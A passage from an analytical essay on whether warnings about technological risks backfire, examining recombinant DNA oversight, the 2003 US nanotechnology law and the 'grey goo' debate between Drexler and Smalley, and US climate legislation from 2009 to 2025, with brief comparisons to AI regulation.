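NIH could bring nearly the whole field of recombinant DNA research under its guidelines without waiting for Congress, because it could threaten to withhold grants. Frontier AI companies pay for their own research, so an official who wanted to do the same for AI would need a new law or some other power over them.

Biologists could also test for the dangers they feared. At Asilomar, two British researchers presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other bacteria in the human gut. K-12 was still the same strain in 1978, so these results still applied. Such results mattered more than the years without an accident. If 250 studies each carry the same independent risk and none causes harm, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 1.2% per study (3 ÷ 250). A risk just below that would still be far too high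 for an experiment that might start an epidemic. AI developers can test their current models for dangerous abilities, but the catastrophic-risk argument is largely about models that don't exist yet.

Commercial interests were present early, but small. In 1974 a Stanford licensing manager read a newspaper article about turning bacteria into factories for medicines and began approaching the scientists about patents, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, but it did not sell shares to the public until October 1980, after the bills had died. Cobb concludes that the time to debate restricting a technology is before large financial interests form around it, and thinks AI is already past that point. Most of the opposition to Kennedy's bill came from learned societies and universities, which had far less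 money than the companies that now lobby Congress on AI.

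## The "grey goo" fear and the US nanotechnology law of 2003

The engineer Eric Drexler warned about machines that nobody had built and that some chemists thought impossible, whereas Berg and his colleagues warned about experiments that biologists could already do. In 2003 the US House of Representatives voted for a study of whether Drexler's machines were feasible, but the final law called for a study of a different question. If frightening talk about the machines caused that change, this is one of the better candidates for a warning that truly backfired.

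### Machines that copy themselves

Nanotechnology now mostly means work on materials and devices a few billionths of a metre across, but Drexler, who popularised the word in the 1980s, had something more ambitious in mind. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described molecular assemblers, machines that would build almost anything atom by atom by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right position. According to *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), he expected them to manufacture goods without pollution, make the solar system accessible and bring people something close to immortality.

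An assembler that can build almost anything can also build another assembler. Drexler imagined one floating in a bottle of suitable chemicals and copying itself in 1,000 seconds. If the number of machines doubled at that rate, there would be about 69 billion after 36 doublings, or ten hours. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, although Drexler noted that the chemicals would run out long before then. "Grey goo" is his name for what might happen if escaped machines could use plants, animals and soil as raw material instead.

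Grey goo would require much more than a working assembler. The machines would also have to find energy and raw materials outdoors and keep copying themselves without anyone supplying parts. A chemist could therefore believe that assemblers are possible and still consider grey goo far-fetched.

Drexler thought somebody would eventually build assemblers, and that the danger was a reason for the United States and its allies to build them first. He didn't ask governments to stop the research.

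Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, drew the opposite conclusion in an April 2000 essay for *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He grouped self-copying nanomachines with genetic engineering and intelligent robots, and argued that people should give up the most dangerous lines of research. Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, about a deadly swarm of tiny machines, brought the idea to many more readers.

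In January 2003 the ETC Group, a campaign organisation based in Canada, called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. Its report discussed self-copying machines, but the proposed moratorium was aimed at ordinary nanoparticles, which companies were already putting into products with little safety testing. The press often confused the two fears. That April, British newspapers ran headlines saying Prince Charles was afraid of grey goo. He wrote the following year that he had never used the phrase and didn't believe tiny robots would devour the planet.

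### Two studies in the House bill

The US government's nanotechnology programme was growing fast despite all this. The White House's funding requests rose from $464 million for 2001 to $849 million for 2004, according to *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), the House Committee on Science's report on the bill that would give the programme a basis in law. The bill dealt with spending and coordination, and put no safety duties on companies.

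In April the committee heard from the president of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, and from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. On 1 May it added two studies to the bill by voice vote. David Wu, an Oregon Democrat, proposed one on the feasibility of "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's newer term for building with assemblers. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, proposed the other, on whether the country needed standards for "safe nanotechnology", including standards for self-replicating machines and their release into the environment. The committee voted down a plan to reserve 5% of the money for research on social and ethical questions.

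The Congressional Record's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003) shows that members discussed the frightening scenarios openly on the House floor six days later. Sherman had just spent two days at a Foresight conference, where he talked at length with Drexler. He thought following even some of the bill's listed standards would put *Prey* "to rest". Brad Miller of North Carolina worried about releasing a "molecular, atomic kudzu", a reference to the imported Japanese vine that has smothered fields and barns in his state.

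Ralph Hall, the committee's senior Democrat, said some concerns seemed "more in the realm of science fiction", much as critics later said of SB 1047. But he added that nanoparticles raised "very real issues" for health and the environment.

Miller made his kudzu remark in support of an amendment from Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat, that would have named toxicology as a research subject. Bell cited early experiments in which carbon nanotubes scarred the lungs of mice and rats. The committee's Republican chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, called the amendment too specific and said the administration also opposed it. The amendment lost on a voice vote, and Bell demanded a recorded one. Nobody in the exchange dismissed concerns about nanoparticle toxicity as another version of the grey goo fear.

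The House passed the bill that day by 405 votes to 19, according to NIH's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*.

### What became of the studies

The Senate passed a revised text on 18 November, the House accepted it two days later, and President George W. Bush signed it on 3 December. The table compares the House committee's bill with the signed law, the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003).

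| | House committee's bill, May 2003 | Signed law, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study | Molecular manufacturing: technical barriers, whether it can work, when, and what research it needs | "Molecular self-assembly": whether it can work |
| Safety study | "Safe nanotechnology" | "Responsible development" |
| Self-replicating machines and their release | In the safety study | In the safety study |
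| Spread of molecular manufacturing | In the safety study | Left out |
| Deadline for the safety study | Six years | First review, due in June 2005 |

In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves through their own chemistry, as soap does when it forms the film of a bubble. Scientists already knew this worked. *The New Atlantis*, a journal sympathetic to Drexler, complained that the change had made the study useless. The industry newsletter *TNT Weekly* compared the study to studying whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick, and at first assumed politicians had confused two similar terms.

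The change was deliberate. Nathan Tinker of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association, described its lobbying in Semiconductor Digest's *Nano re-created in business's image; is this the best of all futures?* (2004). In autumn 2003, he said, the Alliance's leaders told the staff of Senator John McCain, whose committee was handling the bill, that the House's language on molecular manufacturing and self-replicating machines was a problem. They wanted the government to concentrate on technologies with "relatively demonstrable market potential in the next 15 years or so". Tinker doubted that a feasibility study, expected to cost about $5 million, would produce much beyond a collection of Drexler's writings.

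The Alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, ridiculed bloggers who blamed a "devious cabal" for the change. But he also said neither serious scientists nor Congress had wanted to play with "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions", according to the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*.

It is clear who asked for the change, but not who wrote the new wording or why the senators agreed. Ordinary bargaining may have played a part. AIP, a physics organisation, noted at the time that the House bill had proposed the two studies and the Senate bill had proposed two research centres. The final law contains versions of all four.

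### Drexler against Smalley

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes (hollow cages of carbon atoms), was a leading advocate of federal funding for nanotechnology. His argument with Drexler appeared in *Chemical & Engineering News* on 1 December 2003, after both chambers had voted, so it can't have caused the change. But he had set out his main objections in *Scientific American* two years earlier.

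Richard Smalley called his two objections to molecular assemblers the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems. To control a reaction, an assembler would need to hold many atoms at once, but its fingers would also be made of atoms and would be too big to fit. The atoms being moved would also stick to the fingers, so the assembler could not release them.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said an assembler would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, and their atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines inside living cells, also work without fingers.

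Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so they could not make silicon, steel and most other materials of modern industry. He asked Drexler to describe any chemistry he had that was as precise as an enzyme's but worked without water. Drexler described something closer to a factory, with conveyors, computers and positioning devices, and said his calculations had survived a decade of scrutiny. Smalley thought pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction.

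Neither man had an experiment that could settle the matter. By then, Drexler was defending factories that would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots", a much less alarming idea than grey goo.

Smalley ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had spoken to about 700 school students near Houston and read 30 of their essays on the theme "Why I Am a Nanogeek". Almost half of the writers assumed that nanobots could copy themselves, and most feared what would happen as the machines spread.

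Drexler thought Smalley was really worried about money, and quoted him as saying, "We should not let this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream scare us away from nanotechnology." Drexler predicted that telling the public the danger was impossible would fail and would leave researchers facing a worse backlash later.

The essays show that some teenagers were frightened, but there is little sign that the fear threatened support for the field. Congress had just authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie surveyed 1,536 Americans in 2004. More than 80% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, and people who expected more benefit than risk outnumbered those who expected the reverse by almost two to one.

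The same ideas had attracted people and money. Smalley acknowledged that reading *Engines of Creation* had started his work in nanotechnology. On the day the House approved the final bill, Michael Burgess, a Texas Republican, cited moving to "an age of self-replication" as a reason for enthusiasm.

### Grey goo recedes

In June 2003, a few weeks after the headlines about Prince Charles, the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology. Their report of July 2004 found no evidence that anyone could build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and discussed grey goo in an annex. It concluded that the ETC Group's proposed moratorium was not justified, but recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals and that companies avoid releasing them into the environment until scientists knew more about their effects.

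Drexler had retreated further a month earlier. He and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued in a journal article that molecular manufacturing didn't need any machine capable of replicating out of control, and that deliberate misuse, such as making weapons, was a greater danger than an accident. He told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". He no longer thought the accident was the main danger, so this wasn't strategic silence.

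The question that the Alliance had wanted kept out of the bill still got an official answer. The law required the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study only self-assembly, but the council's committee chose to consider molecular manufacturing as well. Its report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would be able to do, and favoured funding experiments to find out. The House bill had set a three-year deadline for its study, so the answer came at about the time Congress would have received it under that bill.

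Research funding and binding rules for ordinary nanoparticles followed slowly, and the rules were much milder than a moratorium. US federal spending on research into the particles' health and environmental effects rose from roughly $35 million in 2005 to about $90 million in 2010. A 2009 EU law required cosmetics companies to identify nanomaterials on their labels from 2013, and in 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency began requiring companies to report on the nanoscale chemicals they make.

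### Whether the fear backfired

No version of the 2003 bill contained a binding rule on self-replicating machines, so people who feared grey goo can't have lost one directly because of that fear. At most, they lost a study that might eventually have led to rules.

Even that is doubtful, because Congress kept the most frightening clause, which concerned the release of self-replicating machines into natural environments, and moved its deadline forward by more than four years. That was the obvious clause to remove if senators were changing the bill to avoid any association with grey goo, but they removed a dry question about feasibility instead. The Alliance had complained about both, so the choice is better evidence of the senators' motives than of the lobbyists'.

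Technical doubt is a plausible rival explanation because it predated the public alarm. *Scientific American* had published a sceptical profile of Drexler in 1996, four years before Joy's essay. The Royal Society, which had no stake in McCain's bill, was also sceptical about self-replicating machines. But doubt alone doesn't explain why anyone would object to a cheap study. *The New Atlantis* argued that people who thought Drexler's ideas were fantasies should have welcomed the chance to disprove them. A sceptic could reply that an official study would make a fringe idea look respectable.

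Advocates of AI rules face less of this problem. The most prominent chemist in nanotechnology said the feared machine was impossible, but many leading AI researchers have signed warnings about their own field.

The budget explanation fits what the lobbyists said, but it is consistent with two different motives. The study was expected to cost $5 million, about 0.14% of the money authorised, so saving that money can hardly have been the aim. The Alliance may have wanted the programme to favour products its members could sell soon, in which case it would have opposed the study even if nobody had heard of grey goo. Or it may have feared that alarmed voters would turn against the whole programme. If so, the frightening talk did help to defeat the study. Tinker's account supports the commercial motive. Smalley clearly worried about public alarm, but there is no evidence that he lobbied against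 the clause.

The best evidence would be the Alliance's letters and emails to McCain's staff in the autumn of 2003, along with the successive drafts. If the Alliance mentioned Joy, *Prey* or public alarm, the case that fear led to the study's removal becomes much stronger. If it wrote only about returns on investment, the commercial explanation is probably right, and if it relied on chemists' objections, technical doubt mattered more.

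It would also help to know how the Alliance treated other distant technologies. The bill as first introduced (reproduced in U.S. Senate, *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, 2003) included praise for quantum computing, which was also many years from market but had no doomsday story attached. If the lobbyists did not object to that praise, their 15-year test was probably not their only reason for opposing Drexler's study.

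A commercial motive backed by technical doubt is the most likely explanation on the available evidence. But the fear also gave Sherman's safety study much of its purpose, and the alarm in Britain probably helped prompt the inquiry that recommended regulating nanoparticles.

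## US climate bills that avoided talking about climate, 2009 to 2025

In 2009 most of the large environmental groups in the United States avoided talking about the danger that concerned them, unlike Paul Berg and Eric Drexler, who had warned the public and then faced the reaction. The groups had a sympathetic new president and a bill to limit greenhouse gases before Congress, and they agreed to promote the bill by talking about jobs and foreign oil instead of global warming. It died in the Senate in 2010. In 2022 Congress passed a large climate law called the Inflation Reduction Act, and in 2025 a new Congress repealed much of it.

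### The advice of 2009

The White House invited environmental leaders to a private briefing on 26 March 2009. Officials had studied polls and focus groups and decided to present climate policy as a source of jobs and growth. Common Dreams (2012), citing the Guardian, reports that Betsy Taylor, a consultant who attended, summed up their message as "This is what you talk about, and don't talk about climate change". Bill McKibben of the campaign group 350.org told the officials this was a mistake because if people had to make big changes, somebody would have to explain why.

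SEJ's *Is David Axelrod Responsible for Climate Change Inaction?* quotes Taylor as saying that most of the groups followed the White House's advice anyway. This was strategic silence in the strict sense, and people who were there have described the decision. None of the AI campaigns has left comparable evidence.

Message researchers gave similar advice. The non-profit ecoAmerica suggested replacing "global warming" with "our deteriorating atmosphere". Its summary reached reporters by accident, and Legal Planet (2009), a law blog, asked how to distinguish better communication from "cynical manipulation".

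In June 2009 the Democratic polling firm Greenberg Quinlan Rosner and the think tank Third Way issued a memo based on a dozen focus groups with swing voters. They wrote that for most voters global warming was "not significant enough on its own to drive support for major energy reform", The Washington Times (2009) reported. They still gave it a minor place in the message. They also wanted to drop "green jobs", which made people think of environmentally friendly soap, and "energy independence", which many voters considered a false promise, according to Scientific American's *How to Sell Cap & Trade*. Campaigners were using both phrases in place of global warming. The pollsters preferred "Get America running on clean energy".

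Frank Luntz, a Republican pollster who had advised his party in 2003 on how to resist climate policy, also tested arguments for the bill. His firm, The Word Doctors (2009), asked people which two arguments would make them most likely to support it. Clean energy made in America got 46%, jobs and economic recovery 37%, and a duty to the planet and our children 35%. The third argument came within two points of the jobs argument, though it isn't quite a warning about climate change. As with the 2025 ranking of AI messages, a low rank doesn't show that an argument reduces support.

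### Bargaining with the companies

The bill came out of private bargaining. In 2007 several environmental groups and large companies formed the U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP). By the end of 2008 it had 32 members, including electric utilities, oil refiners, carmakers and five environmental groups (Bartosiewicz and Miley 2013, *The Too Polite Revolution*). The members negotiated a detailed cap-and-trade plan and published it in January 2009.

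Under cap and trade, the government limits total emissions and issues permits that companies can buy and sell. Suppose one power company can cut a tonne of emissions for $10 and another for $40. The first can cut an extra tonne and sell its spare permit to the second for $25, which leaves each of them $15 better off. Total emissions stay under the limit, and the government lowers the limit every few years.

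Companies pass much of the cost on to their customers, so energy from fossil fuels gets more expensive. The reason to accept the higher prices is that they limit climate change. A campaigner who leaves that reason out has to argue that more expensive energy will be good for jobs, which is much harder to believe.

As a candidate, Barack Obama had promised to auction all the permits, but the bill gave most of them away at first to win over industry. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) argues that the bargaining was lopsided from the start. A company could help write the bill through USCAP while its trade association lobbied against it. The environmental groups had no second plan, so they kept conceding. In return, the companies were supposed to deliver Republican votes, because Democrats from coal or oil states could not be relied on (*The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation*,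 Harvard Magazine, 2013).

### From the House to the Senate

Henry Waxman of California and Ed Markey of Massachusetts sponsored the bill in the House, which passed it in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. Forty-four Democrats voted against it, and it would have failed without the votes of eight Republicans.

That summer, protesters from the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, confronted Democrats at public meetings in their districts. Opponents called the bill "cap and tax" and said it would cost a family up to $3,100 a year. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost about $175 per household in 2020, but people kept repeating the larger figure. In a poll shortly before the House vote, only 24% of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

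Supporters answered with a campaign called Clean Energy Works, which placed about 200 organisers in 28 states and spent about $50 million on advertising. Its slogan was "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security". Skocpol found that the campaigners' advertisements rarely told families what the bill would do for them and rarely dramatised the danger of climate change. Bartosiewicz and Miley, who interviewed more than 75 people involved, concluded that the groups had not expected such a backlash and began their Senate campaign too late.

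Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection, however, campaigned openly about the "climate crisis" with $80 million to $100 million a year. Voters heard both messages, so 2009 is a less clear test of whether silence works than the White House briefing suggests.

In the Senate, supporters of the climate bill needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Their position worsened in January 2010, when Republican Scott Brown won a special election in Massachusetts. John McCain, who had sponsored earlier climate bills, faced a primary challenge from the right and backed away. In April, an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, which made it harder to offer new drilling in exchange for votes. Lindsey Graham, the main Republican negotiator, withdrew a few days later. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, gave up on the bill in July without holding a vote.

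The campaign avoided talking about global warming, but its opponents talked about it anyway. Skocpol cites a count in which 19 of 20 serious Republican challengers for Senate seats in 2010 called the science inconclusive or wrong.

### Skocpol's diagnosis and the replies

Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, compared the climate bill with Obama's health reform, which became law in March 2010 despite the same recession and many of the same protesters. Health reformers had built a national network of unions and community groups. When many Democrats wanted to give up after Brown's victory, local members of the network pressed them to pass the bill. The climate campaign had lobbyists and advertisements but no comparable network.

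Her title comes from an environmental leader who told her, "I can't work on a problem if I cannot name it." She criticises campaigners for using euphemisms instead of the word "climate", but she does not blame the bill's failure on them. In a later article for Grist, an environmental news site, she wrote that the problem she wanted people to name was Republican extremism. She also thinks environmental groups waste money on choosing phrases, because members of Congress respond to organised voters rather than to shallow shifts in national polls.

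Others blamed the recession, or Obama for putting health care first and failing to lead. Skocpol replies that health reform passed in the same recession, and that the White House helped round up the final votes for the climate bill in the House. The Senate bill lacked support from Republicans, and she doubts that a Democratic president could have persuaded them.

Joe Romm of the Center for American Progress said the climate bill had 51 votes in the Senate and that Obama could have forced it through using reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority. Skocpol replied that more than two dozen Democratic senators had voted in April 2009 to rule out reconciliation for climate legislation. Eric Pooley of the Environmental Defense Fund thought the plan was sound but poorly executed. The Carbon Tax Center (2013), which campaigns for a tax on carbon, argued that the fatal flaw was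 hiding the price people would pay.

The House vote roughly shows how much the 60-vote rule mattered. About 17% of House Democrats voted against the bill and about 5% of Republicans voted for it. If senators had split the same way when Democrats held 60 seats, the bill would have had about 52 votes. Romm's figure was therefore plausible, but the bill would still have been about eight votes short. The real gap was probably larger, since thinly populated states with coal and oil have more weight in the Senate.

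Those figures also weaken Skocpol's comparison. By the time Brown won, the Senate had passed a health bill with 60 votes, so the House could approve that text and Congress could amend it afterwards by a simple majority. The Senate had passed no climate bill that a grassroots network could have rescued. A better network might have changed a few votes, but changing eight would have been hard. Advocates who talked plainly about global warming would have faced the same obstacle, so silence probably did not kill the bill, though there is no sign that it won any votes either.

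### The Inflation Reduction Act

In 2022 Democrats held 50 Senate seats. By using reconciliation, they could pass a bill without Republican votes if every Democrat supported it and the vice president broke the tie. Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state, had refused to support an earlier, larger bill, partly because he feared it would worsen inflation. In mid-July he seemed to have rejected its climate spending for good.

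Manchin then resumed secret talks with Chuck Schumer, the majority leader. On 27 July they announced a deal called the Inflation Reduction Act, which surprised most of their colleagues. The secrecy helped protect a separate bill to subsidise semiconductor factories, which Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, had threatened to block if Democrats kept pursuing their budget bill. The Senate passed the semiconductor bill only hours before the announcement. It approved the Inflation Reduction Act by 51 to 50 on 7 August, and the House followed by 220 to 207 on 12 August, with no Republican votes in either chamber.

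Congress could pass the law within three weeks of the announcement because staff had already spent more than a year drafting many of the provisions for the earlier bill.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 is a weaker example of strategic silence. Its name suited Manchin and the public's worries about inflation, which was above 9% that summer. But although Schumer and Manchin negotiated in secret, Democrats openly celebrated the law as the largest climate investment in American history. Manchin also won concessions on oil and gas leasing, which probably mattered more to him than the name.

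The law also placed a much smaller burden on the public than Waxman–Markey would have. It offered tax credits, grants and loans for clean energy, which its sponsors valued at about $369 billion over ten years, and did not cap emissions. A fee on methane leaks from oil and gas operations was one of its few penalties. Subsidies are easier to pass than limits, and they fit reconciliation's budget rules. Because the law had a different policy and needed a smaller share of votes, its success is weak evidence of whether avoiding the word "climate" helped.

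The Inflation Reduction Act's name may have made the law harder to recognise. A year after it passed, a Washington Post–University of Maryland poll found that 71% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. *Democrats Don't Have to Campaign on Climate Change Anymore* (2026) reports that polls in 2024 still found that most had barely heard of it. President Biden said in August 2023 that he wished he had called it something else.

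Campaigners thought publicity would help. Climate Power's *Voter Tracking Poll for 2024 Cycle* (2024) surveyed 1,908 likely voters in seven battleground states in July and found that approval of the law had risen since March. The group concluded that people liked the law more as they learned about it. But Climate Power exists to promote such policies, and voters who approve of a law in a survey may not vote to defend it.

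### What Congress repealed in 2025

Donald Trump had promised to cancel unspent money from what he called the "misnamed" Inflation Reduction Act. Republicans had their chance with the 2025 budget bill, from which the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. Hours later, senators passed the rest of the bill by 51 to 50, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

| Part of the 2022 law | What the 2025 law did |
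|---|---|
| Credits for electric cars | Ended them on 30 September 2025 |
| Credits for home solar panels, insulation and heat pumps | Ended them on 31 December 2025 |
| Credits for wind and solar power | Limited them to projects that start construction by 4 July 2026 or are running by the end of 2027 |
| Methane fee | Postponed it by ten years, to 2034 |
| Credits for grid batteries, geothermal and new nuclear plants | Kept them into the 2030s, with restrictions on Chinese suppliers |
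| Credits for carbon capture | Kept them and raised some payments |
| Credits for cleaner transport fuels | Extended them by two years, to the end of 2029 |

Trump ended or shortened the support in the law that most households could use, along with its credits for the two fastest-growing sources of clean power. The American Prospect goes too far in saying that he "disposed of" the law.

Low public awareness seems a natural explanation, since voters are unlikely to defend a law they have never heard of. The 2017 attempt to repeal Obama's health reform supports this. By then millions of people knew what they stood to lose, many of them protested, and repeal failed in the Senate by one vote.

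The pattern within the climate law suggests the opposite. The credits for electric cars, probably its best-known part, ended first, while the credit for carbon capture, which few voters have heard of, survived. The credits that did best were backed by established industries with Republican allies: nuclear operators, oil companies that inject carbon dioxide underground, and farmers who grow crops for fuel. This looks more like Culpepper's quiet politics, in which organised business wins on issues that voters ignore.

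Public attention did not guarantee protection from cuts either. The same law cut projected federal spending on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, by roughly $900 billion over ten years, although Medicaid received far more publicity than the energy credits.

Support from local businesses also gave the energy credits only limited protection. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the credits, which had brought factories to many of their districts. Nearly all of them voted for the final repeal bill, which also contained their party's tax cuts. Low salience may have made repeal easier, but Republican control of Congress and the political risk to members of opposing the bill mattered more.

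Skocpol had recommended cap-and-dividend, a more visible design in which the government would sell the permits and pay most of the proceeds to citizens. A 2009 bill on these lines would have paid a family of four about $1,100 a year. She expected voters to defend a cheque they could see. Canada tried something close to this, with a carbon price on fuel and regular payments to households. Its government still ended the consumer carbon price in April 2025 after a long campaign against it, which suggests that a visible benefit doesn't protect a law if opponents make the cost more visible.

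### The dispute over "climate hushing"

After losing the 2024 election, Democrats argued again about whether to mention climate. In September 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, published a report titled "The First Rule About Solving Climate Change: Don't Say Climate Change". It found that battleground-state voters agreed climate change was a problem but that "addressing it is not a priority for them", as quoted in Inside Climate News' *Are ‘Climate Hushers’ Lurking in the Democratic Party?* The following spring, Matthew Huber, a geographer at Syracuse University, argued in the New York Times that Democrats should talk about affordable energy and that, on climate, "it might be better to say nothing at all", according to Inside Climate News' *Elected Democrats Have Embraced ‘Climate Hushing’*.

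Huber's case is stronger than the same advice was in 2009, because renewable energy is now much cheaper. A law that makes it easier to build solar farms can lower emissions even if everyone who votes for it does so to cut electricity bills. The 2009 bill would have raised the price of fossil energy, so its supporters had to justify the cost.

Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island leads the other side. He popularised the term "climate husher" in January 2026, as Negin (2026) recounts in *‘Climate hushing’ and the midterm elections*. Whitehouse says voters lose enthusiasm for a subject when their leaders stop mentioning it. He also told Grist that climate change is raising the cost of living, through insurance premiums and grocery bills, so Democrats needn't choose between them.

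The most relevant test is a pair of surveys that researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, ran in the summer of 2026 with about 3,500 people in total. Matto Mildenberger, who worked on them, said that adding climate change to a Democratic message was "neutral to helpful", according to Grist's *‘Climate hushing’ has swept the Democratic Party* (2026). Voters gave climate low priority in Searchlight's poll, but that isn't evidence that mentioning it does harm, so the two findings are compatible. Tré Easton, Searchlight's vice president for public affairs, now rejects the idea that his organisation wants silence on climate.

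Supporters of clean energy have good evidence for talking about prices as well. *New Poll of Battleground State Voters* (Baumann and Allen, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey for EDF Action, the Environmental Defense Fund's political arm, in which voters wanted action on rising electricity bills and strongly disliked the rollback of clean energy. Like Climate Power's survey, it was done for an advocacy group, but its findings do not require candidates to avoid the word "climate".

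Most Democratic candidates in 2026 avoided the word "climate". *Climate Change Is on the Ballot* (Featherstone, 2026) describes how some connected environmental issues with household costs. The party won both chambers of Congress in November, so avoiding the word was compatible with winning, but the result doesn't show that it helped, since the other party held the White House and prices were high.

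Avoiding climate during a campaign may cause problems after the election. The newly elected Democrats promised to expand health care and investigate the administration, but many left climate out of their stated agendas, according to SEJ's *Democrats Won Big. Does That Mean Climate Is Back On The Agenda?* (2026). Both sides of the dispute over whether to mention climate have mostly measured whether a message wins elections, while campaigners for a climate law need to know whether the winners will pass one. They may have to wait years to find out, because Trump can veto bills until January 2029.
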